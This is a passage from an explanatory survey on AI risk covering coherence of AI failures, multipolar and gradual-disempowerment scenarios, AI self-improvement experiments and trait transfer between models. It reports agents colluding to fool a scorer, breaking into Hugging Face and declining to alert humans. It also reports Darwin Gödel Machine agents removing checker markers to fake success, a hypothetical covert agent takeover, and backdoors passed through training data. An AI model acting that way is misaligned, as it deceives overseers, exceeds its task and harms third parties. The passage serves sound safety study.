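The usual reply is that economic pressure favours agents. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), the essayist Gwern Branwen had already argued that a system which acts for itself will outperform one that waits for a person to approve each step, because it is faster and because choosing its own actions helps it learn. Customers would then pay for agents. AI companies have since moved a long way in this direction, with models that work for hours on a single instruction. Each run still has a set task and a limited budget, so the form of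 current systems fits Drexler's description quite well, but it is unclear whether the limits on each task will hold.

### Measuring whether failures are coherent

In 2023 the researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein proposed what he called the hot mess theory of intelligence, that cleverer entities tend to behave less coherently and fit the description of a single goal less well. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, a study that includes Sohl-Dickstein among its authors, turned this into a measurement. They gave a model the same task many times, usually at least 30, and split its errors in two. Bias is the part of the error that shows up every time, as when a model keeps choosing the same wrong answer. Variance is the part that changes from one attempt to the next. Their measure, error-incoherence, is the share of the total error that comes from variance:

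error = bias² + variance

error-incoherence = variance / error

On coding tasks, they recorded which automatic tests each attempt passed. If a model passes a test in a share p of its attempts, its average squared error on that test is 1 − p. The bias part is (1 − p)² and the variance part is p(1 − p), so error-incoherence is p.

| Attempts that pass the test | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
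|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Half | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Nine in ten | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.9 |

Hägele and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of open models on programming problems and on questions about science, general knowledge and safety. Error-incoherence rose with the length of a model's reasoning or the number of actions it took. Harder questions need longer reasoning, so the rise could simply reflect difficulty. To check, the researchers split the attempts at each question into those with more reasoning than the median and those with less. The longer attempts were markedly less coherent, although the two groups were about equally accurate.

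Larger Qwen3 models, up to 32 billion parameters, were more coherent than smaller ones on easy questions. On the hardest questions they were equally or less coherent, though the trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the networks got larger, they improved faster at aiming for the right point than at moving towards it steadily. Hägele and colleagues conclude that future failures are likely to resemble industrial accidents more than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

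This is the best direct evidence against expecting a coherent misaligned optimiser, but it has limits. In the table, a model that fails a test only one time in ten scores 0.9, whatever causes the failure. If a schemer sabotaged one job in ten at random, its errors would count as highly incoherent. This scoring effect can't explain the result for longer reasoning, where accuracy was about equal. The models date from 2025, and most of the tasks had known right answers. Hägele and colleagues believe that none of the tasks had a badly specified goal, and they note that where developers do train for the wrong thing, more capable models could make errors that are mostly bias.

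Averaging several of o4-mini's answers to the same question reduced variance in inverse proportion to the number of answers and left bias unchanged. For example, if bias² is 0.1 and variance is 0.3, three-quarters of the error is incoherent. Averaging eight attempts cuts the variance to 0.04, so nearly three-quarters of the remaining error is bias. A laboratory training a model can make repeated attempts, but an agent acting in the world often can't.

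### Disasters with many systems and no mastermind

Things could still go very badly without a single misaligned optimiser. In *What Failure Looks Like* (2019), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano described two ways this could happen. In the first, AI makes society much better at pursuing what it can measure, without helping it get what it actually wants. Police forces reduce reported crime without reducing actual crime, and companies raise profits without providing more of value. As AI takes over more decisions, people gradually become unable to notice or correct the problem. In the second, training unintentionally produces some systems that seek influence, because doing so helps them perform well on many tasks. These systems behave usefully until a war, a cyberattack or some other shock causes many of them to fail at once, and people can't regain control.

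In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021), Andrew Critch, a researcher at Berkeley, shifted attention from the systems to the competition between them. In his main story, companies automate their management because firms that do so outperform those that don't. The automated companies come to trade mostly with one another and eventually use up things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and breathable air. No company plans this. If one slows down, others take its place, so the outcome would be much the same whichever companies were involved.

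Christiano answered that AI systems which truly served their owners would warn them where things were heading and help them agree to stop. If he is right, Critch's story still contains an alignment failure, spread over many systems. Critch thought that even if each system were well aligned with its owner, the owners might still fail to resolve the competition between them, as often happens among people with excellent advisers.

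*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, describes a scenario in which even less has to go wrong. Governments and markets serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. If AI replaces people in those roles, institutions will be under less pressure to look after them, just as a state that lives on oil money can neglect its citizens. Losing influence in one area also makes it harder to keep influence in others, because people with less economic power have less political power.

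It is difficult to show that the loss of control in the slow stories would be permanent. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that handing over decisions isn't enough, since people may keep the right to overrule their systems, have replacements for them, and have institutions that can change the arrangement. A slow story therefore needs a reason why all of these would fail while there was still time to use them. Its advantage over the paperclip story is that it doesn't depend on any claim about the inner structure of an AI system.

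Self-improvement plays a different part in these accounts, where every company uses its systems to build the next ones and no single line of systems matters much. Competition selects the successors, and it may favour systems that attract customers rather than systems their makers understand.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI gave a set of hacking exercises to tens of thousands of AI agents, each supposed to work alone. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages and sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files within a week. About 700 then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and broke into its systems.

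The trouble began mostly with exercises that were impossible to solve in the required way, which the designers estimate make up 30–40% of the total. Agents given one of these started looking for ways to cheat, and within hours they could work out the expected answers. But they believed that an automatic scorer would also read the record of their work and reject any answer they had reached improperly, so they set out to fool it. As METR understands it, OpenAI wasn't using such a check, so the agents could have handed in their answers and received full marks.

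The attack on Hugging Face grew out of the search for information about this scorer. METR used an AI system to label the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour, and an agent could receive several labels. The system labelled 97 agents as interested in the scorer, 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' records, 66 as wanting shared infrastructure or passwords, 44 as exploring opportunistically, and 21 as wanting to help other agents. The investigators didn't have time to check these labels closely.

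Some of this looks like instrumental convergence. Agents often went ahead with the attack without a clear idea of how it would help them, hoping to find something useful, and some reasoned that more general capabilities would benefit the group. Several projects also needed an agent to risk failing its own exercise so that the others could learn from the result, and agents volunteered, sometimes under pressure. One agent with a large remaining budget concluded, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." Cotra, one of the investigators, told Patel that agents tended to accept a loss when the benefit to the group was large, and that some refused when it was small.

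No single agent directed the attack. One agent sent about a tenth of all the assignments while it was active, and 9 of 30 agents in a random sample had received work that could be traced to it, but the main organisers were other agents. Coordination was also patchy. Agents accidentally impersonated one another and overwrote one another's work, and one announced a risky step and allowed about 40 seconds for objections.

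Agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task. At least one decided not to take part, and another vetoed a plan to email a stranger from a hacked account. But these doubts rarely changed what agents did. METR searched about 1,300 records and found three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried.

About 95% of the agents were copies of one internal research model. Patel thinks this helps explain why none reported the attack, because copies in the same situation will tend to make the same choice, whereas a conspiracy of 700 people would include some who disagreed. If each of 700 agents had an independent 1% chance of reporting the attack, the chance that none did would be less than one in a thousand. If they all shared one disposition, and there was a 1% chance that it would lead them to report, the chance that none did would be 99%. A developer that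 relies on some copies to expose the others may therefore have much less protection than it would from the same number of independent agents.

The agents could have cooperated without sharing a secret goal. OpenAI had trained its agents to work together through an approved tool, and according to Cotra, OpenAI's report indicates that agents had also set up unapproved message boards during training. Patel suggests that earlier training may have rewarded groups of agents jointly.

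The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the records. Copies of that model made up the other 5% of the agents, and the investigators note that they couldn't rule out deception in its analysis. They studied only agents that had used the message board, so the report doesn't show how often an agent with an impossible exercise gives up.

The incident fits neither side of the debate neatly. The agents pursued one aim for days, across many separate runs, so their behaviour is hard to describe as a hot mess. Yet the aim was to fool a check that didn't exist. Each agent had the kind of bounded task Drexler had in mind, but the boundary failed when the agents could talk to one another.

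### A muddled builder and a coherent successor

Several of these objections are about the AI systems that exist at the time of the objection. If AI systems design their successors, a system that is not a coherent optimiser could still build one, so an objection that holds for the first system may fail for a later one.

An AI system could make its successor more of an optimiser without intending to. Companies want models that finish long tasks without getting sidetracked, so they will ask their research agents to make the next model more reliable. Hägele and colleagues think that AI systems won't act as optimisers without considerable effort, because very few of the ways a system could behave amount to pursuing a fixed goal, but a laboratory with thousands of research agents could devote a lot of effort to this.

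Training can also filter out a predecessor's inconsistency while keeping its consistent mistakes. Suppose the predecessor writes a grader that misjudges one attempt in ten at random. Over millions of attempts, those errors mostly cancel out, and the successor learns roughly the intended behaviour. If the grader instead always gives full marks to one way of cheating, the successor learns to cheat. So a predecessor whose failures were nearly all variance, apart from one consistent mistake, could produce a successor whose failures were nearly all bias.

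Drexler's argument is exposed to the same problem, because someone has to choose to keep each new system within bounds. A bounded research service asked for the best possible system to run a company might deliver a long-running agent, complete its task and stop. Hanson's argument depends on rivals having comparable systems at the time, and a later system might improve too quickly for them to copy it. The objections to the coherence theorems apply equally to every generation because they concern what follows from the mathematics, but they only remove one reason to expect an optimiser and don't prevent anyone from building one.

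Cotra (2026), in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, describes a scenario in which a group of agents, rather than a single AI, sets up a hidden operation inside an AI company. The group draws in newer and more capable models and tries to align them to its interests. Those models then hide the operation better and weaken the company's monitoring, until the group controls how the company develops AI. Cotra writes that the July incident felt "more than 50% of the way" to a takeover of this kind, though the agents weren't really trying to do anything like it, and that agents would probably be able to set up such an operation within six months. Her percentage is an impression. Aligning a stronger model to a group's interests would also be at least as hard as the problem that Salib thinks would deter a single AI.

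None of this makes a coherent misaligned successor likely. The same effort could produce a reliable system with the goals its developers intended, or another muddled one. A more capable muddled system could also be dangerous if it failed while controlling something important.

Tests of one model are weak evidence about its successor, so developers could repeat the Hot Mess measurements on each generation and check the size of the bias as well as its share of the error. A model that makes fewer mistakes than its predecessor, but makes the same ones every time, would deserve closer study before it started work on the next model.

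## Experiments in which AI systems improve or train AI systems

The growth models depend on how much an AI system contributes to building a better one, which nobody has measured well. Several teams have tested parts of this directly by letting AI systems rewrite software, speed up training code or train other models. The systems have done best on tasks where a computer could score the result.

An AI agent consists of a model and a harness, the ordinary software that gives the model its instructions, tools and memory, and these experiments can improve either one. A change to the harness takes effect at once, needs little compute to try and produces code that people can read, but it doesn't make the model itself more capable. Improving the model requires training, which uses far more compute and changes weights that people can't read the way they read code.

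### Five levels of self-improvement

*The Last AI Built by Humans*, a September 2026 paper by Duan and colleagues from ByteDance, Tsinghua University and other Chinese institutions, sorts self-improving systems into five levels. According to CNA's *Chinese researchers map out five-stage plan for AI to improve*, a system at level 1 follows improvement procedures designed by human engineers, and at level 2 it chooses how to upgrade itself. Systems at levels 3 and 4 work out what new information or experience they need and adapt to changes after release. A level 5 system keeps refining the methods used to improve AI.

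An improvement counts only if it lasts beyond a single task and successors inherit it, so a chatbot that corrects one answer doesn't qualify. The levels describe how much of the work the AI does, not how capable the result is. A system could reach level 5 and still stop finding improvements soon afterwards.

### Better code around the same model

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that uses tests where Schmidhuber's Gödel machine requires proofs. The program starts with a single coding agent that can run commands and edit files. In each round, it picks an agent from an archive, favouring those with few offspring and high scores on a programming benchmark. That agent reads the logs of its own attempts at the benchmark, proposes a new feature and adds it to a copy of its own code. The copy joins the archive if it can still edit code.

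The agents could change any of their own code, including their tools and workflows. The models they ran on, mainly Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the rules for running the archive stayed the same. Automatic tests scored the results. After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the problems in a sample of SWE-bench, a set of real software faults, up from 20% for the first agent. On Polyglot, a benchmark that covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%.

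Most of the changes were sensible engineering. One let the agent edit a few lines of a file instead of replacing the whole file. Another had it make several attempts at each problem and use a model to pick the best. The changes also worked with other models. When both ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the first agent solved 19% of the SWE-bench problems and the best evolved agent solved 59.5%.

When Zhang, Hu and colleagues kept the agent that made the changes fixed, early progress soon tapered off, so letting that agent change seems to have helped. But making several attempts at each problem is another way to use extra compute. *Dalek* (2026) cites a study that compared automatically evolved harnesses with simpler ways of using extra compute on the same budget, and the evolved harnesses did not consistently do better. Some of the Darwin Gödel Machine's gain might therefore have been possible without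 self-improvement.

Picking the best of many agents also inflates the winner's score. Suppose 80 agents can each solve 40% of problems of a certain kind, and each takes a separate test of 50 problems. Luck alone would raise the top score to about 57%. This may have happened on Polyglot, where the score rose from 14% to 38% on the 50 problems that guided the search, but the gain on the full benchmark was almost a third smaller. *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026) describes a later system, AIDE², that guards against this by keeping only changes that hold up on separate benchmarks.

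In a separate experiment with the Darwin Gödel Machine, Zhang, Hu and colleagues wanted to stop agents from falsely claiming to have used tools, such as a program that runs tests. Their checking code detected false claims by looking for markers in the agents' logs. Some agents cheated by removing the code that produced the markers, although their instructions told them not to. The checker then reported success even though the false claims had continued.

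The researchers could trace this trick because the archive kept every change as readable code. If training had taught a model to fool the checker, they would have had no such record. The episode is a small example of how reward hacking could lead to a dangerous successor.

On the five-level scale, the Darwin Gödel Machine belongs at level 2, since it chose its own upgrades. It also edited the program that made later edits, which resembles level 5, but its selection rule was based on the assumption that a better coder would be better at improving itself. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, that instead evaluates agents by how well their descendants perform. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) describes another later system, Hyperagents, in which one part of the program does the tasks, a second part improves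 the first, and both can be modified.

### Faster training code

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve has produced improvements that Google used to train its models. People supply a program and an automatic test that scores it. Google's Gemini models propose edits, and the best versions become starting points for more edits. The models and the test stay fixed. In a 2025 white paper, Novikov, Vũ and colleagues report that AlphaEvolve made an important piece of Gemini's training code 23% faster on average, which cut total training time by 1%. It also found a better way to assign jobs to computers in Google's data centres, which recovered 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing capacity.

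Thorstad's point about bottlenecks applies here. If making a piece of code 23% faster saves 1% of the total time, that code took up only about 5% of the total.

AlphaEvolve sped up the training of later models from the same family as the ones it uses, so there was a real feedback loop. But at 1% per round, halving the training time would take 69 rounds, and Novikov and colleagues say the loop takes months. Later rounds could save more if they also improved other parts of the work. People chose what to improve and how to score it, so AlphaEvolve is closest to level 1.

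Anthropic has given successive Claude models a similar but much smaller job. Each model receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible. The training task stays fixed, and the score is based on measured running time. According to the company's *When AI Builds Itself* (2026), the speed-up rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. Anthropic estimates that a skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a speed-up of 4 times.

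That is a large improvement in less than a year, but a 52-fold speed-up is possible only if the original code wastes about 98% of its running time. Engineers have spent years tuning the code that trains the largest models, so it probably has much less waste to remove. The exercise tests each Claude model on the same slow code, and the model's improvements to that code don't produce the next Claude. The company's staff built the new models separately, with help from AI.

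### Training another model

In *A-Evolve-Training*, Shi, He and colleagues (2026) let a system built at Amazon handle post-training, the training that follows pre-training, for Nemotron, an open Nvidia model with 30 billion parameters. The aim was to prepare the model for a public logic-puzzle competition.

The system ran for four rounds over several weeks. In each round, eight AI workers started with the same training code, which people had checked. One worker ran the code unchanged to show how much the scores varied by chance. The other seven tried changes to the training data, schedule and other parts of the recipe, launched training runs and fixed failures. A planning agent used their results to rewrite the search plan for the next round.

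The original code, the evaluation methods and a set of rules for the planning agent stayed fixed. Workers had no memory of earlier rounds, and no round started from a previous round's winning model. The system used an internal test to guide its work, but the deciding measure of its performance was its score on the competition's public leaderboard.

| Round | Internal test | Public leaderboard |
|---|---|---|
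| Starting code | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.86 |

The best human entry scored 0.87, and the system ranked eighth out of about 4,000 entries at the start of June 2026. This is a strong result for a system that ran without human help once people had prepared the code. But it comes from a single campaign, and the system checked the leaderboard after every round to decide what to try next, so the final score was not fully independent of the search.

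In the third round, the internal score stopped being a reliable measure of progress. The workers raised it to a record, partly by improving at equation puzzles, where their score rose from about 0.65 to as high as 0.82, but the leaderboard score barely moved. The planning agent then told the workers to distrust gains on the internal test and to look for changes that might lower the internal score while raising the leaderboard score.

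Shi and colleagues regard this reversal as a discovery by the system. The correction was useful, but the fixed rules already required the planning agent to trust the leaderboard over the internal test. Without the leaderboard, the system would have had little reason to doubt a score of 0.93. Developers have no comparable external test of whether a successor has the goals they intended.

The workers chose their own changes, as at level 2, and rewriting the search plan was a limited version of what level 5 requires. But the retrained Nemotron never took over the workers' job, so the experiment did not produce a successor that built its own successor. Shi and colleagues also ran the system on Nemotron models with 120 billion and 550 billion parameters. The process finished at both sizes, but there was no human result to compare the runs with.

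Other attempts have had more modest results. In *EvoMaster* (2026), an agent trained a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model to answer questions from GPQA, a set of difficult science questions with four options each. The agent could change the training data and format, but not the official test. The model's first version scored zero. The agent found the fault, changed the format of the training examples and ended with 30.13%. Random guessing would get 25%, and the standard error was about 2 points, so the finished model did only a little better than chance.

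An October 2026 experiment, *Self-Evolving Agents through Privileged Retrospective Distillation*, came closer to a repeated loop in which a model's own weights change. Two open models, with 8 billion and 14 billion parameters, went through ten rounds of self-training under a fixed method and were evaluated on benchmark tasks. Their success at household tasks in a text-based simulation rose well above its starting level, though it did not rise in every round. In simulated science experiments, the gains came mostly in the later rounds. The models hardly improved at answering questions by searching. The results probably differed because some tasks left the models more useful behaviour to learn than others.

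### Research questions without a score

*MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026) surveyed 45 recent self-improving systems and found that 69% improve against a target that a machine can easily check. Much of the research behind a new model has no such target, because researchers must first decide which question is worth asking and what would count as an answer.

Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested this harder kind of work. They gave agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 the central question from each of two unpublished papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars of compute, and could choose their methods but not the question. The researchers who wrote the papers judged the results.

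The agents did all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on either question, and the original authors rejected both papers. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and got a similar result.

Two papers are a small sample, and researchers who have already answered a question may judge a different answer too harshly. But because the work was unpublished, the agents were unlikely to have seen the answers in training, and the graders knew the questions better than an ordinary reviewer would. Shi and colleagues cite a 2025 benchmark in which agents struggled to reproduce known improvements to a small model, even with detailed hints. By July 2026, agents could handle the engineering in two current research projects but still had difficulty with the research itself.

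The experiment is hard to place on the five-level scale because no system retained an improvement. But it suggests what would be difficult at the upper levels, where the AI has to find out what it needs to know and improve its methods for doing so.

### When gains compound

A higher score at the end of an experiment shows that the final system is better, but not that the process of improvement is getting better. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, separate five claims that researchers make about self-improving systems and describe the evidence each one needs.

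| Claim | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| The final system is better | A gain on tasks that played no part in development, with an independent grader |
| Gains accumulate | A rising score on the same outside test after each round |
| The process is repeatable | Gains in two or more full runs from the same start |
| The improver is better | Better successors than an earlier improver produces from the same start and budget |
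| Gains compound | Repeated comparisons in which the improver's advantage keeps growing |

A single gain can be valuable without leading to another. AlphaEvolve's faster training code saves Google money every time the company uses it, but the saving alone doesn't make AlphaEvolve better at finding the next one. Gains can also accumulate under a fixed procedure, as when engineers fix one fault after another. They compound only if they make the improver more effective, so that each version produces larger gains than the last.

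When a later version of a system makes larger improvements, the reason may be its starting program rather than greater skill. Suppose the first version raises a program's score from 40 to 45, and the fifth version raises its own program's score from 60 to 70. The fifth version's gain is twice as large, but it started with a different program. Chen and colleagues recommend giving both versions the same program and budget. If each then raises the score from 40 to 45, the later version is no better at making improvements, even though its own program scored higher.

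Chen and colleagues examined 90 studies that describe their own systems as recursive self-improvement. Of these, 60% tested the result on tasks that had not been used to select changes, and 22% evaluated two or more repeats of the whole process. Twenty-six claimed to have produced a better improver, but only four compared the old and new improvers from the same starting point with the same budget.

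The Darwin Gödel Machine's comparison with a fixed improver shows that allowing the improver to change helped over a full run. It doesn't meet this standard because it doesn't show how much better a late agent is than an early one at improving the same code. In A-Evolve-Training, the leaderboard score rose by 2 points in each of the first two rounds and 1 point in each of the last two, so the gains did not accelerate. By then the score was close to the best human entry, and improvement may have been getting harder.

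Some self-improvement loops make performance worse. In STOP, an earlier experiment that *Dalek* describes, a program that improves other programs is also applied to its own code. The model stays fixed, and a separate function scores the result. Average performance rose over successive rounds with GPT-4 but fell with weaker models. This pattern loosely resembles von Neumann's critical level of complexity, though STOP tested only a few models. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, who also relate present-day systems to von Neumann's idea, find that most loops level off quickly and that models often fail to correct their own reasoning without outside feedback.

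A self-improvement loop can also appear to make progress when it has made none. Chen and colleagues describe a self-play study in which a model acting as its own judge accepted more and more of its answers, while the share that matched hidden correct answers stayed the same. In a robotics study, changes to a robot's skills repeatedly passed their tests, yet the robot never completed the task. If the judge in such a loop shares the builder's mistakes, extra rounds may make the system more confident without improving it.

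Better testing can reduce this problem. Chen and colleagues cite a method called REUSE that controls how often a system accepts a change that isn't a real improvement. In live experiments, up to 20.7% of the changes that existing methods accepted weren't real improvements. REUSE accepted no such changes, though it still needs a test that measures the right thing.

### Bentley's objection

Peter Bentley, a professor of digital biology at University College London, doubts that experiments such as A-Evolve-Training lead towards AI that creates its own successors. In Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?*, he calls the idea that AI will start generating better and better AI by itself "nonsense". He points out that computer systems have improved themselves in response to feedback for decades. It is much harder to do the research needed for a more powerful successor without depending on human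 expertise and physical infrastructure. In his view, a system would have to improve its own training and hardware, and test itself exhaustively in the real world.

Bentley is right that self-improvement is not new. In 2017, DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go by playing against itself and became far stronger than any person. But being good at Go did not help it design Go programs. A coding agent is different because its harness is code, so getting better at coding can also help it improve itself. That makes a recursive process possible, though the process may not go far.

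The strongest evidence for Bentley's view comes from Kirgis and colleagues, whose agents could build everything the research required but could not answer its questions. The more successful systems also relied heavily on people. Amazon's researchers prepared working code, chose the competition and wrote the rules for which score the planning agent should trust. Another sceptic, quoted in Der Spiegel (2026), argues that a truly self-learning system would need only the instruction to develop a superintelligence, whereas people still decide which part of the code today's AI should improve.

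John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, takes a similar view in the Los Angeles Times article *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026). He says that years of attempts to have AI train new AI have brought minor improvements but no big creative leaps. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, replies that companies are now much closer to such leaps. He cites Anthropic's own account of how much of its research AI does, which doesn't show that AI has made a leap.

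Some results count against Bentley. A-Evolve-Training did improve a model's training, and its score came within one point of the best human entry. AlphaEvolve has proposed a small simplification to a circuit in one of Google's AI chips, though people had to check the design and factories still have to make the chip. The skills that AI lacks can also change quickly. Hindustan Times' *Will artificial intelligence soon escape human control?* notes that designing new algorithms seemed one of the safer jobs until AlphaEvolve began doing it. The article suggests that AI may take longer to learn other parts of the work, such as negotiating for a collection of undigitised scientific papers.

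A successor also doesn't have to meet conditions as strict as Bentley's. Better software can produce a more capable model on the same chips, and a company can buy more chips for its AI. Real-world testing matters a great deal for robots, as the failed robotics study suggests, but computers can test a model's programming or hacking skills entirely within a data centre.

His objection is strongest against AI that develops its successors without people, but the argument about dangerous successors doesn't depend on AI working alone. A company could supply the chips, choose the goals and approve every training run, and still release a model that its AI agents had trained badly. According to Live Science, Duan and colleagues acknowledge that people may need to supervise successive improvements, and that the cost of developing and testing new models could outweigh the benefits.

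A direct test of Bentley's claim would have an AI system train a new model, then have that model train a successor. The claim would be much weaker if the new model trained a better successor than the original system could with the same starting point and budget, and if that successor was better still at training models. None of the experiments described here has run this test.

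## Experiments on what a model passes to models trained with its help

The argument about dangerous successors assumes that a model's good goals do not automatically pass to its successors. Bad traits might still pass on, and companies already make this possible by training models on text that other models wrote. Since 2025, several teams have tested which traits carry over, in some cases by giving a model a harmless quirk and checking whether the next model has it too.

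### A preference carried by numbers

In July 2025, Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues described an effect they called subliminal learning, in which one model picks up another's trait from data that have nothing to do with it. The model with the trait is the teacher, and the model that learns from it is the student. Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the experiment in five steps:

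1. They gave a model a trait by instructing it, for example, that it loved pandas.
2. They asked this teacher to continue lists of numbers and collected 30,000 answers.
3. They threw out any answer that wasn't a properly formatted list of numbers and kept 10,000 of the rest.
4. They trained a fresh copy of the original model on those lists, without the instruction about pandas.
5. They asked this student for its favourite animal.

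Cloud and colleagues reported that OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano named the owl as its favourite animal 12% of the time before training on numbers from an owl-favouring teacher model, and more than 60% of the time afterwards. They also passed broad misalignment from teacher to student, and used computer code and written reasoning as training data as well as numbers. In the replication, one teacher was instructed to favour Donald Trump. Its student, the small open model Qwen2.5-7B, named him in about 78% of answers, against 0.06% for a control student trained on numbers from a model without that instruction.

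Filtering doesn't help much, because there is no single number to remove. When van der Weijden and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell the panda-loving model's lists from ordinary ones, it did barely better than chance. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) describes a test on very small models in which researchers replaced every number with a random draw from the teacher's number frequencies, and between 40% and 92% of the transfer survived. Slight biases in how often the teacher uses each number, too weak to notice in any one list, may add up over thousands of lists.

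Students can also copy a teacher's trait inaccurately. In experiments with favourite colours, *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that students sometimes picked up a related colour more strongly than the teacher's own. In the replication, some students became less likely to name their teacher's favourite animal.

### Why the two models must match

Cloud and colleagues found that the trait passed from teacher to student when both came from the same base model, but not from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. They explained this with a theorem.

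Suppose the teacher and student start with identical weights, and the teacher takes one small training step, Δ, that makes it fonder of owls. Let J be the table of how much each output on the number task changes when each weight changes slightly. The teacher's outputs on that task now differ from the student's by about JΔ. If the student takes a small step to close the gap, its weights move in this direction:

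student's step ∝ JᵀJΔ

Multiplying the two steps together shows whether they point the same way:

Δ · JᵀJΔ = |JΔ|² ≥ 0

A square can't be negative, so for small enough steps the student never moves away from the teacher's preference for owls, whatever data it trains on. If the student starts with different weights, it has a different J, and the product can be positive or negative. The theorem holds only for tiny steps and doesn't give the size of the effect.

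A successor that a company trains from scratch should therefore be less likely to pick up the old model's traits than one it makes by training the old model further. However, *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) cites recent work in which traits did pass between different models when the teacher was asked about a wide range of subjects, and companies also train on broad text rather than lists of numbers.

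### A fragile effect that can last ten generations

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, argue that the effect depends on LoRA, a method that adapts a model with less computation by training a small add-on and leaving the original weights unchanged. In their experiments, the transfer was strongest with add-ons of moderate size and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the instructions at the top of the conversation. One student named the wolf in 50% of its answers when those instructions matched the ones from its training, but in 13% when they were missing, close to its 9% rate before training.

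The objection is serious for anyone who expects the effect in large training runs. Its implications for the original GPT results are less clear, because OpenAI doesn't publish how its fine-tuning service works. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) proposes that the student learns something close to one constant shift in the model's internal activity, which would fit the small add-ons. Some models also seem nearly immune. Van der Weijden and colleagues saw almost no transfer in Ministral, a model from the French company Mistral.

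*Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tracked a fondness for owls through ten generations of models. Each student was a fresh copy of the same base model, trained only on numbers from the previous model in its chain. The original teachers mentioned owls in every answer about animals. First-generation students did so in 55.6% of answers and tenth-generation students in 21.1%, while the untrained base model never did. After the first generation, the rate fell by about a tenth with each generation. A trait that developers wanted to keep would also fade if nothing else reinforced it. Vo and colleagues chose two of their three chains because those teachers produced plenty of usable numbers, so the rates may not be typical.

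When they removed the usual instructions, the tenth students stopped mentioning owls, but measurements of their internal activity still detected the trait on every question. When the difference between a tenth student's activity and the base model's was added to the base model's activity, the base model mentioned owls too. A company that tested only the students' answers, and only under different instructions, would have missed the trait.

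A liking for owls is very different from a dangerous disposition. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026), by a team that includes some of the original researchers, tested more complicated traits. Models passed on the first two traits in the table through number lists, and the third through answers to unrelated questions.

| Trait | Teacher | Student | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
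| Trying to cheat in a chess game that is otherwise unwinnable | Nearly all games | 58.3% | 10.9% before training |
| Answering in French if the prompt contains a woman's name | 95.5% | 23.5% | 0% for men's names |
| Counting letters correctly | 95.2% | 59.8% | 27.3% before training |

The French rule is a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a trigger sets off, which is roughly what someone planting a secret loyalty would need. But Dubiński and colleagues made the transfer easier in the chess and French experiments by training the student on the probabilities the teacher gave to its 32 most likely next tokens at each point, which contain far more information than the numbers alone. With only the numbers, the student needed 50 times as much data to learn the French rule and learned it less strongly. They regard their results as proof that such transfer is possible and make no claim about how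 often it happens in commercial training.

### A narrow fault with broad effects

A model that prepares training data for its successor can also do harm through the content of that data. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on thousands of programming requests answered with insecure code and no warning. The resulting model sometimes answered questions unrelated to programming with malicious advice or arguments that AI should enslave humans.

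In that study's best-known result, 20% of answers were misaligned. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that this figure comes from eight questions the researchers picked afterwards because those questions had produced interesting behaviour. On 48 questions fixed in advance, the rate was 6%, which is a better guide to how the model usually behaved.

*Follow the Gradient* (2026) notes that models trained on secure code did not change in this way, and neither did models trained on insecure code that the user had requested for teaching. This suggests that insecure code alone doesn't cause the change, and that the model learns something about the kind of assistant that would slip a flaw into someone's program without telling them. Later work found internal features resembling a misaligned persona, and strengthening or weakening these features changed how misaligned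 the model was.

Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, but it appeared in both training runs for only 2 of 12 open models. Those two were among the largest, with more than 200 billion parameters. In most cases the misalignment also came late. On average, the models had learned 93% of the coding task by the last saved version before it appeared, so stopping earlier would have avoided it with little loss of learning on the task. Finding that point requires testing for misalignment during training and having a properly trained model for comparison.

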